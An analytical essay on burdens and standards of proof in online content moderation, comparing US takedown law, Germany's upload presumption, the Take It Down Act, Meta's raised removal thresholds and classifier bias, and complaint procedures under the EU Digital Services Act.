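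"Bre Petrunko" is a Bulgarian folk song from the 19th century, and it belongs to nobody. In October 2026, Media Nov Records claimed copyright in a recording of it that the musician Samantha Shokin had made five years earlier. The year-old company posts AI-generated loop videos on YouTube in bulk and sells an automated takedown tool. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, says that YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. When a 404 Media reporter emailed Media Nov, it dropped the claim within minutes on the ground that the video had no views or revenue, although it had 125,000 views.

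If YouTube had passed on a counter-notice, Media Nov would have had to sue over a folk song or drop its claim. Judging by how quickly it gave in to a reporter, it would have dropped the claim. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show how the process can fail. Media Nov never had to produce any evidence, and the uploader had no way to make it do so.

### Germany's presumption for uploaders

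European law puts platforms under more pressure to block. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes services such as YouTube responsible for what their users upload, as Waiblinger and Pukas explain in *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law* (2022). To avoid liability, they must try to obtain licences and block works that copyright owners have identified. Article 17 also requires that lawful uses such as quotation and parody stay available, but a filter that finds matching sounds or images cannot distinguish a parody from a copy.

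Germany's answer was a law of May 2021 on the copyright responsibility of platforms, the text of which is in GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) (GEMA collects royalties for composers and music publishers). The law presumes that an upload is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- It contains less than half of any work by someone else, although it may use a whole image.
- It combines the borrowed part with other content.
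- The borrowed part is either minor or flagged by the uploader as legally permitted.

A use is minor if it takes up to 15 seconds of a film, 15 seconds of a soundtrack, 160 characters of a text or 125 kilobytes of an image. It must also be non-commercial or earn only insignificant income. For larger uses, a platform that is about to block an upload automatically must tell the user about the owner's request and let the user flag the use as a quotation, parody or other permitted use. If the filter catches the material only after it has gone online, the presumption applies for 48 hours even without a flag, which gives the user time to add one.

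The platform must publish an upload that meets the conditions and tell the copyright owner at once. The owner can then challenge the presumption through the platform's complaints procedure. The complaint must give reasons, everyone involved must have a chance to comment, and an impartial human must decide within a week. The upload stays online until a person has reviewed it (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17*, 2021).

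An uploader therefore needs no evidence for a short clip and can meet the burden of production for a longer one with one click. The owner carries the burden of persuasion, and the law does not set the standard of proof as a percentage.

A copyright owner whom the platform treats as trusted can have an upload blocked immediately, until the complaint is decided, by declaring that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the upload online would seriously damage the work's commercial exploitation. A person must check the upload before the owner makes this declaration. If the owner asks, the presumption also does not apply to films and live broadcasts, such as football matches, until their first showing is over.

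The German law also penalizes misuse. Anyone who intentionally or negligently has a platform block a work that is in the public domain or belongs to someone else owes damages to both the platform and the user. This is a lower bar than in American law, which requires that the person acted knowingly. Repeat offenders temporarily lose access to the blocking procedure, and users who repeatedly flag unlawful uses as permitted lose the ability to flag. A users' association can sue a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads. The law sets no fee per mistake, though researchers have tested such fees in the laboratory. The platform must pay authors, through a collecting society, for uses that stay up under the presumption.

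The presumption would not have kept Shokin's video online. The video contained an entire song, so a filter working from Media Nov's claim would have found more than half of a work and blocked the video even if she had flagged it. Other rules would have protected her. A person would have had to decide her complaint within a week, Media Nov could have owed her damages for carelessness, and YouTube would have had to do its best to prevent further blocks on the same folk song.

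It is less clear how closely platforms follow the law in practice. Brieske and Peukert (2022) checked the German-language terms of platforms including SoundCloud and Pinterest four times between July and November 2021, as the law took effect. They found few changes to the terms and large differences in how the services used content recognition. Terms are an imperfect guide to what a platform does, and platforms may have needed more than a few months to revise them. Still, a user who reads only the terms may not learn that the presumption exists.

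### The EU Court on filters

Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the part of Article 17 that leads platforms to filter uploads, arguing that it violated freedom of expression. The Court refused in April 2022. Like the German law, its reasoning deals with the choice between preventing wrongful blocks and correcting them afterwards.

The judges accepted much of Poland's premise. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that platforms have to review uploads before publication to escape liability, and that there was no current alternative to automatic tools at the volumes involved. This restricts users' freedom of expression, but according to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the restriction is acceptable because the directive includes the necessary safeguards.

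The safeguards matter most for the burden of proof. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU held that a filter which cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms do not have to block content if finding it unlawful would require their own independent legal assessment, and copyright owners must first supply the relevant information about their works. The complaints procedure, with its human review, is additional to these protections, so a platform cannot block freely and rely on appeals to correct its mistakes.

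That is very different from section 512, where the counter-notice is the uploader's main protection. The Court left it to national legislatures to strike the balance and did not rule on the German law. The German thresholds pick out the matches on which a filter is least reliable and leave the next step to the copyright owner. They do not really distinguish lawful from unlawful uses, since a 14-second clip can infringe and a 40-second quotation can be legal.

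### Twelve seconds of film

Suppose a film student posts a six-minute review on a channel that earns no money. The review contains a 12-second clip, with sound, from a two-hour film, and the studio's software finds the clip on a Monday.

If the studio sends a section 512 notice to an American platform that day, the platform takes the review down. The student files a counter-notice on Tuesday, giving her home address. The platform must then restore the review between the Tuesday two weeks later and the following Monday, unless the studio sues. It almost certainly won't, so the review returns and nobody decides whether the clip was fair use. If the student doesn't file a counter-notice, perhaps because its mention of perjury frightens her, the review stays down.

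On YouTube the studio might use Content ID instead. If it took all the time allowed, she could wait 30 days for an answer to her dispute, seven more for her appeal, and 10 business days after a counter-notice, about seven weeks in all.

The clip is below both of the German law's 15-second limits, makes up a tiny part of the film, and is surrounded by the student's commentary. The review therefore goes online on Monday, and the platform informs the studio. If the studio complains on Tuesday, a person has to decide by the next Tuesday, and the review stays up in the meantime. A trusted studio could have it blocked sooner, but it would have to argue that a 12-second clip seriously damages the exploitation of a two-hour film. If the clip ran for 20 seconds, or the channel earned significant income, the student would have to flag the clip as a quotation to get the same protection.

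| Question | Section 512 | German law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The studio sends a notice, and after the removal the student has to respond | The studio has to complain about a review that is already online |
| Who must produce evidence? | Each side states its belief, and only the student's is under oath | The studio gives reasons, and the student may comment |
| How sure must the decider be? | Nobody decides unless the studio sues | No percentage, but a tie goes to the student |
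| What happens on silence? | If the student is silent the review stays down; if the studio is silent it returns after 10 to 14 business days | If the studio is silent the review stays up |
| Who reviews? | A federal court, if the case gets that far | An impartial person, within a week |
| Who pays? | The student loses at least two weeks of viewers | The platform pays for the use, and the studio bears the delay |

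The German default also protects uploads that may infringe copyright. A channel that strings together 14-second highlights with a little chatter in between would stay up until somebody complained, whereas an American platform would remove it on request. Which default leads to fewer mistakes depends on whether rightsholders are more likely to complain about infringing uploads than uploaders are to contest wrongful removals.

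Suppose filters find 1,000 clips, 200 lawful and 800 infringing, and only one lawful uploader in ten contests a removal. (In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals made through YouTube's web form.) If every clip comes down first, 180 lawful clips stay down. If every clip stays up first, as under the German default, and owners complain about only one infringing clip in ten, 720 infringing clips stay up, four times as many errors. But if owners complain about nine in ten, only 80 stay up. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the German default does better once owners complain about more than 77.5% of the infringing clips.

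Studios and record labels already run software that looks for their works, which is a good argument for asking them to complain before anything is removed. The argument is weaker for an independent photographer with no software and no staff, because a rule that removes nothing until she complains may in practice let others use her work without permission.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

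The Take It Down Act, an American law of 2025, applies a removal-first default to intimate images published without consent, which are far more harmful than a film clip. The act makes it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted must sign the request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, but does not have to swear an oath.

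The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites that week. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours. The law firm Reed Smith advises in *Covered platforms* that one complaint is enough proof against a platform if it shows a valid request and an image that is still live.

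The Act gives the uploader no comparable procedure, such as a counter-notice, and does not require the platform to tell uploaders that their material has been removed. It also protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the image was lawful. An uploader can still use whatever appeal the platform offers, or go to court, but the Act gives the platform no incentive to consider an appeal.

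These incentives set a standard of proof without stating one. Let p be the probability that an image really is covered, L the penalty for leaving a covered image up, and c what the platform loses by removing a lawful one, mainly the goodwill of one user. A platform that considers only its own costs removes the image whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (L + c).

If c is $10 and L is $53,088, the threshold is about 0.02%, so the platform would remove an image even if the request had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sound. Most violations will never lead to a penalty, but even if only one in a hundred did, the threshold would still be below 2%.

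Speed matters greatly to genuine victims because each hour an image stays online allows more copies, which no later ruling can undo. By Kaplow's reasoning about surgery, a low standard for removal is right when delay does so much more harm than a mistaken removal. A section 512 counter-notice would suit these cases poorly because the victim would have to sue within about two weeks to keep the image down.

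Allowing an appeal need not slow removal. The Act could have let uploaders object while the image stayed down, with a person deciding the objection and no need for the victim to go to court. A journalist whose lawful news photograph was removed because of a false request would then lose it for some days instead of permanently, and a victim's image would go back up only if the reviewer made a mistake.

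## Meta's higher confidence threshold for automatic removal

The Take It Down Act pushes platforms towards a very low standard of proof without stating one. A platform that removes posts automatically has to set its standard as a number in its software, called the confidence threshold. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would raise its thresholds, which amounts to requiring stronger proof before it removes a post. Meta has since published regular figures on its mistakes and on the rule-breaking content that people still see.

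### Where to set the threshold

The platform's private calculation under the Take It Down Act becomes a general rule once its costs include the harm to everyone affected. With p again the probability of a violation, let W be the cost of a wrongful removal and M that of a missed violation. Removal is cheaper on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M).

Suppose a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, as it might be for political jokes. The threshold for removal is then 4/5, or 0.8. A post that is 70% likely to break the rule should stay up, because the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if it is removed and 0.7 if it is left up. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, as it might be for threats, the threshold drops to 1/5, or 0.2. The same post should be removed, because the expected harm is 0.3 if it is removed and 0.7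 × 4 = 2.8 if it is left up.

The formula can also be used to infer the relative harm of the two errors from a threshold. The café owner's platform removes posts that score above 0.90, which makes sense only if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation. That ratio is hard to defend for threats of violence. The platform might still choose 0.90 because a person checks the posts that score a little lower, or because its engineers don't trust the scores.

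### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula requires a probability, but a classifier gives only a score. The score can be used as a probability if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the content scored 0.8 breaks the rule. A classifier can rank posts well from harmless to harmful and still be badly calibrated.

Suppose a platform considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, and only 60% of the posts its classifier scores at 0.8 really break the rule. If it removes 1,000 of these posts, it takes down 400 harmless ones, which does as much harm as 1,600 missed violations. Leaving all 1,000 up would have meant only 600 missed violations. A removal threshold of 0.8 would have been right if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of a violation, as the engineers assumed.

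A platform can test calibration by having people label a sample of posts at each score, then move the threshold to the score at which 80% of posts break the rule. It has to repeat this because calibration drifts. For example, when thousands of people share a threat to condemn it, a score that used to indicate a real threat becomes much weaker evidence.

### What Meta changed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the change in a video. Meta's filters had looked for every kind of violation. They would now focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence before taking down content". Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful material.

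Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the higher threshold to mistaken removals. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. It then audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. It raised thresholds on others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

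The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes. EFF (2025) pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would not limit its looser enforcement to contentious topics in American politics.

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would have kept the café owner's post online, along with any real threat that scored 0.94. The other part of the change, waiting for reports, requires someone insulted by a stranger to find the form and complain. Before January 2025, a filter might have removed the insult before she saw it.

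### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

Meta said that it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly. Both figures are reductions in the number of mistakes, which a platform can achieve just by removing less, as Social Media Today objected.

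Meta acted on 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If 15% of removals were wrong in both periods, wrongful removals would have fallen from about 1.1 million to about 510,000 without any gain in accuracy.

Precision is a better test because it doesn't improve merely when a platform removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. So about one in eleven or twelve of Meta's removals is now wrong, compared with one or two in ten before the change. The improvement is large if the true figure in December 2024 was near two in ten,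 but slight if it was near one in ten.

Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. That could still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

An average precision of 91% is a poor measure of how accurate the least certain removals are, and those are the ones a threshold controls. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, and 800 of the removals are 97% likely to be right while 200 are 67% likely, its average precision is 91%. But if wrongful removals are four times as bad as missed violations, the platform should have left those 200 posts up.

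Meta produces the precision figures itself. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label samples of removed content as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third breaks ties. The measurement covers most, but not all, enforcement actions. If the labellers see only the post, they may repeat the original mistake. Someone who looks at the café owner's screenshot without knowing who wrote the threat could well mark the removal as correct.

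Appeals and restored posts also fell in early 2025, but both would fall if Meta removed less content, and appeals are an unreliable count of errors. Meta's later summaries omit figures for both, although its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has headings for them under the hateful conduct rule. The summaries also omit the confidence thresholds and the precision for each language.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug interrupted this improvement for a very brief period in late 2025, more than doubling the number of wrongful removals.

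### Whether harm rose

To track missed violations, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content which breaks its rules. It has described prevalence as largely stable in each report since the change. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest exception:

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
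| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Higher again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the news |

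The share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but no report mentions this because each compares one period only with the one before. The new labelling makes the early and late figures hard to compare, and even the highest is only about one view in 500. But Meta itself attributed the rise in spring 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which is the trade-off Zuckerberg had predicted.

Outside critics report much larger increases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026). Threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900.

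According to AFP's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), Meta said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025 and that it could not address the findings because CCDH had not shared the report before publication.

Both sets of figures could be right. Prevalence is an average over everything people view, so threats against 100 politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing it. Meta also relaxed some of its rules on gender and sexual identity in January 2025, so posts that the rules now allow no longer count as violations, even if their targets find them hateful.

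CCDH used language models to classify the comments, and a manual check found the classifications about 79% accurate, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. If the error rate stayed constant, the fourfold ratio would be roughly unchanged. The timing is a bigger problem, because the second six months coincided with the start of a new presidency, when people may have been angrier at politicians regardless of what Meta did. A comparison with another platform over the same months would have helped separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of the new presidency.

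There is also evidence on how well Meta's new reliance on reports might work. Instagram removed 7% of the hateful and extremist content flagged by researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. Some of the rest may have complied with Meta's rules. If much of it did not, then requiring people to report abuse before Meta acts gives them the work of reporting, often without getting the abuse removed.

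The advocacy groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed users and concluded that harmful content had increased. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes that Meta declined to comment on the survey. The groups asked Meta to hire an independent assessor, according to UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*. An assessor with access to removed posts could check both Meta's precision figures and its missed violations, which none of the outside studies can do.

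### Language models as second reviewers

A platform can get a second review before deciding whether to remove a post. Keep W at 4 and M at 1, and suppose that this review is always right and costs 0.5. To minimize expected cost, the platform should leave a post up when confidence is below 0.5, remove it automatically above 0.875, and review everything in between. If the review costs only 0.1, the platform should review everything between 0.1 and 0.975. A lower review cost therefore justifies both a higher threshold for automatic removal and reviewing more posts.

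Language models can review posts at low cost. In early 2025 Meta was testing models it had trained on its rules, and it used them to take posts out of the queue for human review when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. This second opinion can only help the person who posted, because it can clear a post but not remove it.

Real reviewers make mistakes, though. A language model might recognise "Charming" as sarcasm where an older classifier detected only a threat, but it would still have no information about who sent the café owner the message.

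Wallace (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that by June 2026 the models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Raising a threshold can't produce both gains at once, so these results would be a real advance if they hold.

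Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account in November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that it has become harder for users to get mistakes corrected. These complaints could be true even if Meta's average is correct. If mistakes fell by 20% on nine-tenths of posts and rose by 50% on the other tenth, the total would still fall by 13%, assuming reviewers had made mistakes at the same rate on both groups.

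The harm a mistake causes also changes from day to day, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for this. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first attributed the suspension to an unusual rate of activity on the account, then cited its network security systems the next day.

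In Brazil's presidential election that month, the winning candidate's campaign accused Meta of restricting its reach. The electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate, which put the burden of persuasion on the platform. Meta replied with a list of measures, including a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, a speed that few other users can expect.

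On the six questions, the procedure for less severe violations has changed like this:

| Question | Before January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | Meta's filters | A user who reports the post |
| Who must produce evidence? | Nobody before removal; the user can add context on appeal | The same |
| How sure must the decider be? | Above a threshold that Meta's reports do not give | Above a higher one, sometimes with further review |
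| What happens on silence? | A post the filter removed stays down unless the user appeals | A post that nobody reports stays up |
| Who reviews? | Human reviewers and older models | Increasingly, language models |
| Who pays? | More of the cost falls on people whose harmless posts disappear | More of it falls on people who see or receive abuse |

### One threshold, different standards of proof

Even a well-chosen threshold can treat people unequally if the scores mean different things for different kinds of speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five commercial services that score text for other companies. They were from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose service is called Perspective. In 2024 the researchers sent them more than five million queries, using four collections of posts that were half hateful and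 half harmless.

The errors varied greatly with the type of speech. These are the results for three of the services on long comments with openly hateful language, and on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate, which belittles a group without using slurs:

| Service | Open hate: harmless posts flagged | Open hate: hateful posts missed | Implicit hate: harmless posts flagged | Implicit hate: hateful posts missed |
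|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

Perspective missed three-quarters of the implicit hate, but when given one hateful and one harmless post from that collection, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. Hartmann and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that thresholds cause some of the errors. A lower threshold would catch more implicit hate. But on a collection of short posts where the hate was explicit, Perspective already flagged 42% of the harmless posts, and a lower threshold would flag even more.

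The services also treated groups differently. They often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate. They missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The groups that hate speech rules exist to protect can therefore lose their own posts while coded attacks on them stay up. Raising the threshold would reduce wrongful removals but leave more coded attacks up.

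Google's service had the most extreme result, flagging 385 of the 400 posts about Jewish people in the implicit-hate collection, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless. At least 185 of the flagged posts must have been harmless, so a hateful post was at most 1.08 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged. In Hay and Spier's worked example, a signal had to be more than six times as likely after a breach as without one to shift the burden. Such a flag is almost worthless as evidence, and a platform that relied on it to remove posts would be applying hardly any standard of proof to people writing about Jews.

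These results come from 2024, and the services may have changed since. Meta uses its own models, which Hartmann and colleagues did not test. Real feeds also contain far less hate than the test collections, which makes a flag less reliable. If one post in 100 were hateful and Perspective performed as it did on open hate, it would flag about 790 hateful posts and 3,270 harmless ones in every 100,000, so about one flag in five would be correct.

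A platform can correct some of this by labelling samples for each language and type of speech, then setting the thresholds so that a violation is equally likely at each one. This takes more work than setting a single threshold, and readers can't tell from Meta's single precision figure for each platform whether it has done so. It also wouldn't fix every classifier. When Hartmann and colleagues mixed the posts about Jewish people in equal parts with a random sample of the collection, Google's service ranked a hateful post above a harmless one only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. No threshold can turn such scores into a useful standard of proof, so those posts need a better model or a person to read them.

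## Internal complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' freedom of expression, but the Act sets no confidence threshold for automatic removal. After a removal, the platform must explain its decision, and the user can then make an internal complaint, which the platform itself decides. The final text from the Council of the European Union sets out both steps in detail but does not directly state who has to prove what.

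The duty to explain covers every service that stores content for its users, however small. The duty to hear complaints covers only online platforms, which also distribute that content to the public, and generally exempts small firms. It probably doesn't cover volunteers' decisions either. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, argues that moderation by Wikipedia's community is unlikely to count as the platform's own unless the platform instructs the community. By that reasoning, Reddit users would usually have no right under the Act to complain when a subreddit's moderators remove their comments.

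### The platform explains first

Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user because it thinks their content is illegal or breaks its terms must send them a statement of reasons. The duty applies to deleted and demoted posts, suspended accounts and blocked payments. The statement must reach the user by the time the restriction starts, and it must include:

- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, including whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative
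- any use it made of automation to find the content or to decide
- the law or rule it thinks the user broke, and why
- the ways to challenge the decision

The platform does not have to send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive commercial material posted in bulk, or if it is carrying out certain official orders.

Suppose the café owner runs her stall in Lyon. The platform could tell her, "Your post broke our rules on violence," but she could appeal more effectively if it wrote, "Our software read the message in your screenshot as a threat from you," because she would then know which fact was in dispute and could explain that a stranger sent the message. Article 17 favours the second version because it requires statements to be as precise as reasonably possible and to let the user make effective use of an appeal, though it does not require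 the platform to disclose her score of 0.94.

Husovec points out that nothing prevents platforms from automating their statements of reasons, and expects the largest ones to do so. If a classifier produces only a score, the platform has to add the reason afterwards, from a template or with a language model. That reason may be clear but have little to do with what caused the removal, in which case the user would contest the wrong point in her complaint.

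If someone reported the post, the platform tells the user who it was only where strictly necessary. Husovec's test is whether the user needs the name to defend themselves. A seller accused of infringing a trademark has to know who claims to own it, but someone accused of posting a sexually explicit picture can argue that it isn't explicit without knowing who complained.

### What a complaint has to contain

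Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The period starts on the day the platform informs the user of the decision, so it does not start if the platform demotes a post without telling the user.

Platforms must design their complaints systems to "enable and facilitate" complaints that are "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". This duty falls on platforms rather than users. The Act's preamble adds that platforms should not insist on formalities such as citing legal provisions, so the café owner can write one sentence in ordinary language.

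A user has to give reasons in her complaint. Under Article 20(4), the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains "sufficient grounds" for the platform to consider that the post was neither illegal nor against its terms. It must also do so if the complaint shows that her conduct did not warrant the measure. A user who admits to one bad joke could use this second ground to contest the loss of a ten-year-old account.

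Under the first ground, the user has to show a negative, as California required veterans to do in *Speiser*. The penalty is much smaller here, and the user doesn't have to swear an oath. But the café owner, like the veterans, has to go first and give the platform a reason to reverse its decision.

People who report content have the same right to complain. If a market trader reports a real threat and the platform leaves it up, the platform must reverse that decision once the trader's complaint gives sufficient grounds to consider it unfounded. The Act therefore favours neither speakers nor the people they may harm. Whoever objects to the first decision must provide grounds, and in practice a classifier has often made that decision.

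Article 20 doesn't suspend the first decision while a complaint is open, so a removed post stays offline. It requires a "timely" answer but doesn't set a number of days. German copyright law, by comparison, keeps many disputed uploads online and gives the platform a week to decide. The café owner's complaint could succeed within a reasonable time and still come too late for Saturday's market. Husovec infers that the platform must at least keep a copy of the post, because the duty to reverse wrong decisions would be meaningless if the platform had permanently deleted the post before the time for complaints ran out.

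Complaining also carries a small risk, because Article 23 obliges platforms to stop processing complaints, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The preamble defines these as complaints that a layperson can see are unfounded without any analysis. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms suspended complainants 1.65 million times on this ground, and people who had filed unfounded reports only 438 times.

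YouTube accounts for 1.52 million of the suspensions, in a half-year when it handled about 7 million complaints. If each suspended person had filed three baseless complaints, those would make up nearly two-thirds of the total. The totals alone don't show whether YouTube receives an extraordinary number of baseless complaints, counts suspensions differently from complaints, or applies "manifestly unfounded" more freely than the preamble allows.

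### No article states a burden of proof

None of the articles on explanations, complaints, outside review and misuse sets a burden or standard of proof for an ordinary complaint. The same chapter does set standards elsewhere. For example, a report makes a platform aware of illegal content, and so puts its protection from liability at risk, only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

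Husovec traces that standard to the EU Court's case law, including its ruling on Poland's challenge to copyright filters. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, had first wanted any report with all the required elements to count as knowledge. Under the final text, if a restaurant complains that a review is false and the platform cannot tell from the report, the platform can leave the review up and stay protected. The standard covers only illegal content. The Act does not specify how clear a breach must be when a platform enforces its own terms, as in the café owner's case.

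Article 20(4) can support two readings. Read literally, it places the burden of persuasion on the user, because the platform must reverse its decision only when the complaint contains sufficient grounds. If the reviewer finds the user's and the platform's versions equally likely, the post stays down.

The other reading relies on Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their rules proportionately and with regard for freedom of expression. A platform with that duty arguably has to be able to justify each restriction. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that Article 14 could in principle bring fundamental rights into disputes between platforms and users, provided that regulators and courts interpret it in line with European and international human rights standards. The Oversight Board's human rights test is similar, and requires the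 company to defend the removal. Article 20(4) is compatible with this reading because it specifies when a platform must reverse a decision but not when it may uphold one.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most in doubtful cases. A reviewer might think there is a 50% chance that the café owner's post broke the rules. If "sufficient grounds" means that she must make the reviewer 70% sure the post complied, the reviewer would reject her complaint. If the platform instead had to make the reviewer 70% sure of a violation, the reviewer would restore the post.

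The literal reading fits the wording of Article 20 better, but in practice the platform decides whether a complaint contains sufficient grounds to reconsider. The platform also wrote the rule and made the first decision. Husovec doubts that a firm in this position can be impartial about its own rules. The Act provides outside review for this reason, and a dispute body or a court does not have to accept the platform's view of whether the grounds were sufficient.

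There is a similar gap over which decisions users can challenge. Article 20 covers restrictions that platforms impose because of the information a user provided. A platform might say that it suspended an account for its behaviour, such as logging in from too many places, and that the user therefore has no right to complain. The ODS Network, which represents dispute bodies, argues that a platform must substantiate such a claim. Dispute bodies have an interest in a wide reading of Article 20, since the same definition determines which cases they can hear. But only the platform has records of the suspicious behaviour, so it can provide evidence more easily than the user.

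On the literal reading, the six questions have these answers:

| Question | Internal complaint under Article 20 |
|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The platform explains, and then the user has to complain |
| Who must produce evidence? | The platform states its facts and reasons; the user gives grounds for reversing |
| How sure must the decider be? | The Act gives no figure, and a tie leaves the first decision in place |
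| What happens on silence? | If the user is silent the post stays down; if the platform is silent it also stays down, though the user can go to a dispute body or a court |
| Who reviews? | The platform, under the supervision of qualified staff |
| Who pays? | The platform pays for the review, and the user bears the delay |

### A form with no room for an explanation

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced that Facebook and Instagram appeared to break the Digital Services Act's rules on challenging moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Commission found that neither platform's appeal system appeared to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have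 breached DSA*, notes the Commission's concern that this makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree and so limits what an appeal can achieve.

The Commission also found that the forms for reporting illegal content had unnecessary steps and what it called dark patterns, meaning interface designs that confuse or discourage people.

Article 20 requires a platform to reverse its decision when a complaint contains sufficient grounds. If the finding is right, Meta's complaint form gives users no space to state any. A user such as the café owner, whose whole case is that somebody else wrote the message, would lose without being able to tell Meta so.

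Meta denied breaching the Act and said it had already changed its reporting options and appeals process in the EU. The Commission's finding seems to conflict with the Oversight Board's account that users can now add context to appeals under all of Meta's content rules. Both could be right if Meta offered a list of ready-made reasons, which the Board might count as context but the Commission might not count as an explanation. The option may also have worked differently in the EU. A list would help the café owner if it included a reason like "I was reporting a threat I received", but she still could not attach the original message as proof.

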